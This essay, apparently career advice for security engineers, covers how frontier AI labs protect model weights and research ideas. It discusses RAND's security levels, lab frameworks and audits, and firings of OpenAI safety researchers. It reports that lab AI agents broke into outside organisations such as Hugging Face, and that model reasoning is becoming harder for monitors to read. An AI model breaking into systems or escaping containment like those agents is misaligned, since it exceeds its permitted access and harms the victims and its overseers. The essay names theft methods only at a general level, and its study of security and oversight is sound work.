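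Brundage wrote a fuller reply to the people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from a sophisticated state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth trying. He concedes that an attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one of them to work. He also concedes that states will spend heavily when they care enough, since the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. But he argues that labs should concentrate on protecting the weights of the few models that matter most, rather than try to protect everything against such attackers.

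Weights are easier to protect than ideas. An employee can memorize a training method and explain it to an outsider in a sentence or two. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters, and a trillion of them take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model to one megabyte per second, a thief using all of that bandwidth would need 23 days to copy the whole file out.

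Almost nobody needs the file containing the model's weights. Customers send a question and get an answer, and most researchers can work in much the same way. Brundage imagines a data centre where only certain kinds of data can pass through the cables, in limited daily amounts, and where anything unusual triggers a careful review. Moving the weights would require several people to agree. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already guard their secret keys with comparable care, and billions of people rely on those keys without having access to them.

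Letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it would remove some of the burden on them. The Security Labs job at Anthropic includes an experiment of this kind. Brundage expects the price to fall if governments pay for research and companies share what they learn. One promising technology, confidential computing, keeps data protected while a chip is working on it, but Brundage says it could not yet handle full-sized models in early 2025.

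This is a persuasive answer to hopelessness. Brundage describes something specific that a lab could build, and says he has yet to see an argument that it's impossible. But the plan gives up on protecting most of the lab's research ideas, which a state with enough chips could use to train its own model. Limits on what leaves the data centre also do little to stop an attacker from slipping poisoned data in. Brundage doesn't expect companies to manage the plan alone, because he accepts that competition keeps them from spending enough, so he asks for government leadership. An engineer who is convinced that the weights can be protected still has to find out whether this particular lab intends to protect them.

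### Which attackers a reckless lab will pay to stop

An engineer who protects a lab from criminals and competitors can distrust its leaders and still expect them to fund the work, because a leak would cost them money. Protecting it from a leading state requires those leaders to slow down their own research, largely for the benefit of people outside the company. Safety researchers need the leaders to do the same. As attackers get stronger, security work therefore becomes more like the alignment research that Barnes feared might come second, and it depends more on the lab's priorities.

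Security work that keeps out criminal gangs is still useful, even if two or three governments can get in whenever they like. A state that steals a model has its own reasons to guard the copy, whereas a gang might sell it to anyone who pays, so keeping gangs out limits the number of dangerous owners. This part of the argument can hold at a lab with a poor safety culture, provided the lab lets its staff carry out the basic measures on RAND's list.

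Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who take these jobs because they fear a catastrophe to concentrate more than other recruits on defending against states, and counted this in their favour. That focus is an advantage at a careful lab, but at a reckless one it will often draw them towards the work their managers are least likely to support, unless a government requires it or helps to pay for it.

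## Judging how well a lab is protected

Labs seldom say publicly which attackers they can keep out, because a detailed answer would help attackers. The engineer from the bank has to rely on a scale that RAND published in 2024 and on indirect evidence of where a lab stands on it. That evidence comes from the labs' own promises, from people who grade or check those promises, and from break-ins.

### RAND's five levels

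RAND defined each security level by the attackers a system should withstand. The table shows the largest operation in each class of attacker and one of the measures RAND expects at that level.

| Level | Attackers | Largest operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
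| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | The lab keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own staff | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights |
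| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | The lab stores the weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal gangs because RAND judged that stopping either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher lacks a gang's money and hacking skill but already has access. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

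RAND says that a system at any of the four lower levels will "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, or most of them. For SL5, the highest level, it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND thought that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at the labs and government specialists, and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are closer to espionage or war, such as reading secrets from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, getting a spy hired, or seizing the building with soldiers. The experts rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology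 company, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond everyone except the state attackers considered at SL4 and SL5, so a lab that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

A lab can't make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. It might protect its main copy of the weights very well and still lose them through a less secure copy kept elsewhere. A claim that a lab is "at SL3" should therefore describe the least protected route to its weights, and an advertisement or blog post about the main copy's security is little help in judging that route.

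Nobody certifies a lab's level, and RAND did not intend the lists of measures as a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Two specialists who agree about how a lab is protected may therefore still place it at different levels because they disagree about the scale.

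RAND also limited the scale to theft of the weights, so it doesn't cover poisoned training data or a model escaping from a test. A lab could deserve a high level and still have its agents break into another company, as several did in the summer of 2026.

Two of RAND's measures for SL4 mainly concern how the company is run, so a lab can't meet them just by buying hardware. The security team must have the power to refuse compromises that other departments want, and managers must put preventing leaks above the organisation's other goals.

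### Plans for SL5 and for protecting ideas

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to keep a determined and capable state out of an internet-connected system. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to work out what a lab would have to build instead. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes about 100 people from labs, government and data-centre companies. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it does not ask them to adopt it now. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

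In this design, a lab does its research and training on a network with no link to the internet. Within it, the machines that handle the weights directly sit in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if every other defence fails, and anything too big for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Staff need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and they work there in pairs.

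The paper acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, a serious drawback for a lab that depends on doing so. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. It counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider but does not yet include measures specific to it. Chips are another obstacle, because the makers of today's commercial AI chips do not try to protect them against physical attacks, and new security features take years to design.

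The draft thanks Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, among others. Their help suggests that both labs' security teams take the problem seriously, but it doesn't commit either company to building anything, and the draft says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. An engineer who wants to work on SL5 should look for evidence that the lab has ordered buildings or hardware, because those are the parts it can't add quickly.

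*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, but a thief with chips and engineers could use a stolen insight in every later model.

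The new report lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most come from the 2024 list, and six are specific to ideas, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation, and learning from a former employee. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit careless staff, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The highest levels of protection would restrict researchers' travel, contacts and computer use.

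RAND now scores the security of weights and ideas separately, and thinks a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Anyone who quotes a lab's security level therefore has to say which of the two it covers.

### What the labs promise

A lab's safety framework is usually the best place to find out which attackers the lab intends to stop. Google DeepMind's framework refers directly to RAND. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework recommends slightly more than SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate that research. It adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. This is reasonable, because RAND meant the lists as a starting point, but it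 gives outsiders little to check.

In October 2024 Anthropic, which has its own security levels, described the controls it planned for its "ASL-3" security standard. Many of them resemble RAND's measures for SL3. Staff would get access to the weights only temporarily, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that never exposed the weights. The company would plant decoys, including fake model weights, and have its offices searched for listening devices. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

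Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is narrower than SL3. Until May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then changed a footnote to exclude any insider who is sophisticated or working under pressure from a state. RAND meant SL3 to cover attackers such as a senior researcher who knows the systems well and decides to steal a model, but ASL-3 may not require Anthropic to stop that person.

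Anthropic's bigger step back was its February 2026 rewrite, which turned the commitment to SL4 into a recommendation to the whole industry. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The existing protections remain, and Anthropic has also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor whose measures work better at a similar cost.

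Researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not have kept. They have a point, because even the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals lacked them. The change still matters to a new recruit, because an engineer building SL4 protections could once have told a reluctant manager that the company had committed to them. Now the engineer can cite only a recommendation and a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". One of these goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. By April Anthropic had done so and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

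Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version since late February, so a candidate should check the date on any summary of the policy.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can overrule it. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released, if it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than theirs and does not raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's protections, like Anthropic's, may therefore depend on what competitors do.

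### Grades and what they measure

Several organisations grade these frameworks, but their grades are not ratings of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers the measures a company says it will use to protect its models. Amazon scored 74% on this group, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%.

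Amazon leads partly because it wrote more. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". It scored zero because it told the public almost nothing. That is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that its models are unprotected, because a company with excellent defences and a short document would also score badly.

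A separate grade covers how clearly each company says what its security has to achieve. Meta scored 75% because it describes how tightly it would restrict access as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI scored 10% because it does not say how much protection would be enough. Meta had disclosed more about its aims and OpenAI more about its methods, so either company could look much better or worse depending on which score someone quotes.

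Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on whether outsiders check the measures, with only 25% each. Anthropic had planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI required independent security audits for models of High capability but gave no details for the next level up. Stelling and colleagues published these scores in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions of theirs in April 2026, so several of the scores are for policies that the companies have since replaced.

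The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a newer set of grades in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed nine companies and gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

None of those is a grade for security. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators, none of them devoted to how well a company protects its weights. That protection is covered under "Risk Treatment", along with safeguards against misuse, and the reviewers give one grade for the whole group of indicators that includes it. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the labs revealed that their models had broken into other organisations. The grades are more useful to the engineer as evidence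 about safety culture. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

### What specialists estimate

People who have talked to the labs' security teams can judge more than people who have only read the labs' policies. In *Security*, a talk recorded in May 2025, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. She warned that this was her own estimate and that no lab states its level publicly.

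In the same talk, Thiergart mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND forbids the practice at SL2 and above, so any lab that allowed it had not fully met SL2, however good the rest of its security was.

The assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, which suggests slow progress. They may not be comparable with Thiergart's earlier estimate, since they come from different people and Thiergart did not name the labs she had in mind. But if both are roughly right, the best-known labs moved up less than one level in a year and a half, while their models became far more attractive to steal.

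Outsiders cannot check such estimates, because they rest on private conversations. Thiergart may be inclined to stress how much remains to be done, because she leads an organisation that exists to close the gap she describes and she encouraged her listeners to join labs' security teams. But the task force depends on the labs' cooperation, which is a reason not to embarrass them. Her estimate is still better evidence about actual defences than a percentage based on a policy document.

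### Laws, audits and resident assessors

The law now requires some labs to put their security plans in writing. A company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must name the kinds of attackers their security should stop and adopt suitable measures, including ones that protect unreleased weights and guard against insiders. This stated goal is close to what RAND's scale measures, so it is worth finding. But signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and a candidate may see only what the company chooses to publish.

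California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. The fine is small for a company that spends billions on training a model. The law may also lead a company to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. For a job applicant, the law is useful mainly because it requires the framework to exist and gives the company a legal reason not to lie in it.

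Someone still has to check whether a lab keeps its written promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to test labs' claims about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Outside audits suit security well because a lab has good reasons to hide the details of its defences from the public but can show them to an auditor who keeps them secret.

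Ordinary security testing by outsiders is common, and RAND expects it from SL2 upwards. From SL3, it also expects a well-funded external team to read the lab's designs and code and try to steal the weights using an employee's access. When a lab mentions an audit, the candidate needs to know whether it included this kind of testing. The auditors may have checked only how the company handles customers' data, which has little to do with model theft.

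Labs have also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can demand narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

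These organisations are known for studying what AI models can do, how they behave and how they work inside. They may well discover that a model has tried to escape, but even a thorough report on a model's behaviour doesn't show whether a spy could copy it. METR comes closest to security work through its separate agreement to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models, but those were failures of containment. A candidate can't safely assume that any assessor has examined how the weights are protected unless the published scope includes it.

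### The intrusion at Anthropic

The public got a rare look at a lab's defences in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up, revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that, according to Cathedral, the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

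Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

The incident is stronger evidence about the security of Anthropic's office systems than about the security of its weights. Anthropic said the weights were untouched, which suggests that it keeps them separate from its office systems but doesn't prove that the separation would hold against someone who tried to get past it. A thief who wanted the weights would have kept going, probably for months, and wouldn't have announced the result.

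Even so, the business systems would have been a useful place for that thief to start. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and impersonating staff, all of which are easier for someone who knows what people earn and what they write to each other. Internal messages can also contain research ideas, so the intrusion is more worrying for Anthropic's insights than for its weights, at least if Cathedral's account of the messages is accurate.

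The attacker's route matters too, because RAND expects a lab to review its suppliers' security at SL2 and to make sure it is as good as the lab's own at SL3. An attacker who gets in through a supplier within half a day has found a gap in one of those measures. One gap doesn't establish the whole company's security level, especially as RAND designed its scale around model weights, but it would be a poor sign if Anthropic's other suppliers were no more secure.

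Cathedral's speed also suggests that the scale may be out of date. In 2024, RAND measured attackers by their staff, time and money, when people did most of the work. A small firm with capable AI agents may now do in hours what RAND expected to take skilled professionals weeks. RAND warned that its estimates of what attackers could do might change substantially. If attackers can now do much more, a lab that met the measures for SL3 in 2024 and hasn't strengthened its security since may no longer be able to keep out the attackers SL3 was meant to stop.

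### The arrest at OpenAI

That month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

If it is true, the case is a clear example of insider risk. An employee doesn't need to break into the building, and a recorder could easily capture an executive explaining a new training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count surveillance inside a company's premises among the dangers specific to insights. RAND's measures for SL3 include routine, meticulous searches for unauthorised devices where the weights are, and a lab that wants to protect its ideas would have to search its meeting rooms as well.

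Google has had a case too, although many people in the field regard it as a leader in security. Thiergart recalled in her talk that an engineer had walked out of the company with more than 500 documents about chip design. Neither case involved weights, but both are reasons for a candidate to take insider-risk jobs seriously and to check whether a lab's framework excludes insiders from the threats the lab promises to stop.

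### The record of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a group of experts, found no confirmed theft of a leading lab's model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later, since neither the intrusion at Anthropic nor the arrest at OpenAI involved a confirmed theft of weights. The large-scale distillation that American agencies alleged in September 2026 doesn't count, because distillation doesn't copy the weights.

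In 2024, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, in which the owner permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. The models came from Meta and Mistral. Such a leak has the same result as a theft, because nobody can recall copies that have spread across the internet.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence of good security than it seems. RAND noted that most intrusions by the most skilled and persistent groups go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public. The clean record does suggest that no criminal gang has stolen a leading model and sold it openly, since buyers would have made that hard to hide.

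### What a candidate can check before applying

An applicant can find out a fair amount from public sources in an afternoon:

- Read the current version of the lab's safety framework and its list of changes. Note which attackers it promises to stop, which it excludes, and whether it has turned any security promise into a goal or a recommendation.
- Compare the measures it describes with RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4. A lab that names no attackers and no measures has given outsiders no reason to believe it is well protected.
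- Check the date and subject of any grade. A score for a framework the lab has since replaced, or one that mixes security with other things, says little about the weights.
- Look for an outside test of security in particular, and find out who did it, when, and whether they tried to reach the weights as an insider would.
- Read the published scope of the lab's resident assessors to see whether it covers security at all.
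- Look up the lab's last known incident. Find out whether its own staff noticed the problem, how long the lab took to tell those affected, and whether it told the public before journalists asked.
- See whether the lab is hiring for the slow and expensive parts of security, such as hardware, data centres and insider risk. A lab that advertises only for product security may not be trying to stop a state.

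## How a poor safety culture reaches the security team

A candidate can learn from public sources what a lab has promised and some of what has gone wrong there, but will find it much harder to learn what happens when a security engineer says a launch should wait.

Barnes's 2024 defence of security jobs relied on OpenAI wanting the work done. A security engineer also needs enough time and staff, managers who will listen to bad news, and some assurance that the lab won't turn the team's tools on its critics. The engineer must also stay able to notice when one of these is missing. A poor safety culture can undermine any of them.

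Few cases are documented. Most are about OpenAI and come from people in conflict with it, and nearly all involve safety researchers. They show what can happen at a lab but not how often it does. A security engineer may have an easier time than these researchers, since a report of a badly configured server doesn't threaten anyone's product. The researchers' experience is more relevant when the engineer's advice would delay a launch or embarrass the people in charge.

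### When security competes with speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he wrote that most leading American labs rejected even basic security measures "if they have any cost or require any prioritization of security". He claimed that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or barriers between projects. RAND found that spring that the first measures it recommended were not in wide use, which is consistent with his account. However, Aschenbrenner isn't a neutral witness, because he had just lost his job and later turned the essay into an investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

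OpenAI has tightened its security since then. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by July 2025 it was running projects under a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may know about it. The effort reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. This supports Barnes, because fear of a competitor seems to have persuaded OpenAI to accept some inconvenience. It's less reassuring about threats that wouldn't harm the company itself.

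Security staff can also lose their jobs when their work serves a commercial purpose. OpenAI confirmed that it had fired some members of its insider-risk team, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The firings came after the US government announced rules to stop sensitive details of AI software from leaving the country, so outside pressure for security was growing. OpenAI may have been reorganising the work, and the firings don't establish that it spent less on security overall. But this is a rare case involving security staff themselves.

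Security can also suffer when a lab reorganises its safety staff. OpenAI's framework requires security controls once a model reaches the High level of capability, so an engineer there needs someone with the authority to say that a model has reached it. The Preparedness team used to assess these capabilities. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July as part of streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

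In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, but the accounts differ over whether there is still a Preparedness team. The arrangement wasn't entirely new. In April 2025, a spokesperson had said that several teams shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By then, two heads of the team had left the role in under a year. OpenAI had moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to other research, and his successor had left to work on healthcare. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it.

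An engineer who thinks a model needs stronger protection has to know who can declare it dangerous enough to require that protection, and at OpenAI the answer has kept changing. These changes don't prove that OpenAI stopped assessing dangerous models.

OpenAI has, however, put safety before speed at least once. Around the start of October 2026, it scrapped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. It had also begun requiring its engineers to use tougher security controls when testing AI systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. But the cancellation followed a summer of public break-ins, and a recruit who joins in a calmer year might find the lab less cautious.

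### Warnings that managers don't want

Aschenbrenner's dismissal is the case closest to a security engineer's work, because his complaint was about security. By his account, he wrote a memo about how OpenAI protected its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, according to *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi. Before firing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and security and about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

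OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. According to NDTV, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denies that it contained anything sensitive. Reports of the interview differ on whether OpenAI gave the document or the memo to the board as its main reason for firing him. In either case, OpenAI denies that the firing was retaliation. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in an October 2026 statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

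Most of the story therefore rests on Aschenbrenner's word. If he is right, he got into trouble less for finding weaknesses than for going over his managers' heads. A security engineer is paid to find weaknesses and could probably have sent the same memo to a security manager safely. But the engineer would lose that protection, as Aschenbrenner did, once managers had heard the warning and done too little, leaving the board as the only place to take it.

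A lab can also overrule a warning in the name of security. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR investigate only the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. The outside researchers also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

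OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect, and its own 38-page report covered the full two months. But METR covered one week in more depth than OpenAI covered any other part of that period. An engineer who wanted outsiders to examine the earlier break-ins would have lost the argument to colleagues whose objections were also about security.

Warnings can go unheeded even when nobody is punished for giving them. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI shortly before the dismissals of October 2026, blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). An optimistic manager can thank an engineer for reporting a risk, believe it is small, and launch on time.

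OpenAI tolerated a good deal of open criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collects posts from before the dismissals, including one each by Mikita Balesni and Korbak, whom OpenAI fired soon afterwards. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

### Insider-risk tools and dissent

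Jasmine Wang was the third researcher OpenAI fired. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff carried out the investigation.

The dispute began with a worry that researchers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning, which today's models write out before they answer. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on preserving this ability. By the summer of 2026, people at several labs were discussing designs that would do more of the reasoning without writing it out. Balesni proposed inside OpenAI that companies agree not to build them. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and said OpenAI had already authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. METR then hired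 Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak was in touch with him too.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

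OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers have described. It says Signal was not an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, although she had asked it nearly a year earlier to remove her access. OpenAI's spokeswoman says the access itself wasn't the problem.

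Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI had good reason to look for a leaker, since a leak could let a rival copy a new model's design. The company may also have evidence that it can't publish. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says the company told him only that he had done it the wrong way. If staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, the cautious ones will stop having them. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns.

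Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said the next day that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to ETV Bharat, and it later named METR as one of the four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is going on, which is harder to check. Balesni has offered a more innocent explanation, saying part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI needed better investigators, which is a reason for a conscientious person to take the job.

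Investigators trying to catch spies look for employees who open unusual files, talk privately to outsiders and delete the messages. A researcher who quietly asks an outside expert about a dangerous model may do all three. Managers decide which of these employees to investigate, and a manager who regards criticism as disloyalty will be tempted to start with the critics.

OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January 2024, a few months after a failed attempt to remove Altman led to a wave of leaks, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. The company wanted someone to analyse "anomalous activities" and promote "a secure culture". That April it fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The timing doesn't show that anyone hired for the job was involved in the firings, or that OpenAI created the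 job to catch critics.

Even Aschenbrenner, in the essay he published after losing his job, argues that a lab should vet and "intensively monitor" the few dozen people who need to know the details of each breakthrough. To keep out the most capable states, he would add constant monitoring of research staff and limits on their freedom to leave. He may well be right that nothing less would work. But a lab that guards against spies this closely also gives its investigators great power over everyone who works there. Better security therefore makes the lab's culture more important, contrary to what the usual exemption for security jobs assumes.

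Clear rules would help, and the three researchers asked OpenAI's board to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic set such a rule when it gave METR access, telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories that are especially likely to leak, including model architectures. Staff can follow this rule without guessing, but it would have kept METR from hearing details of the designs that worried Balesni. Someone considering an insider-risk job should ask who can open an investigation, who reviews it if the suspect has criticised the person who opened it, and whether the accused gets the reasons in writing.

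### How the job changes the engineer

Someone who joins a lab with doubts may lose them for poor reasons. Several people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees can change their minds simply because of the people around them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and notes that colleagues may also have good arguments. It also worries about pay, which is high and often structured to reward staying through the first few years, so some people stay longer than they think they should.

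The sums have grown since 80,000 Hours wrote that. By August 2026 OpenAI had bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A security engineer who holds shares before such a sale gains if the next model launches on time and may lose if the public hears about a break-in, yet is supposed to give honest advice on both matters.

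Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on their incentives. He was therefore not surprised that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo doesn't regret joining and thinks he probably made a positive difference, but he regrets staying so long, since he had been thinking of leaving before the board crisis of November 2023.

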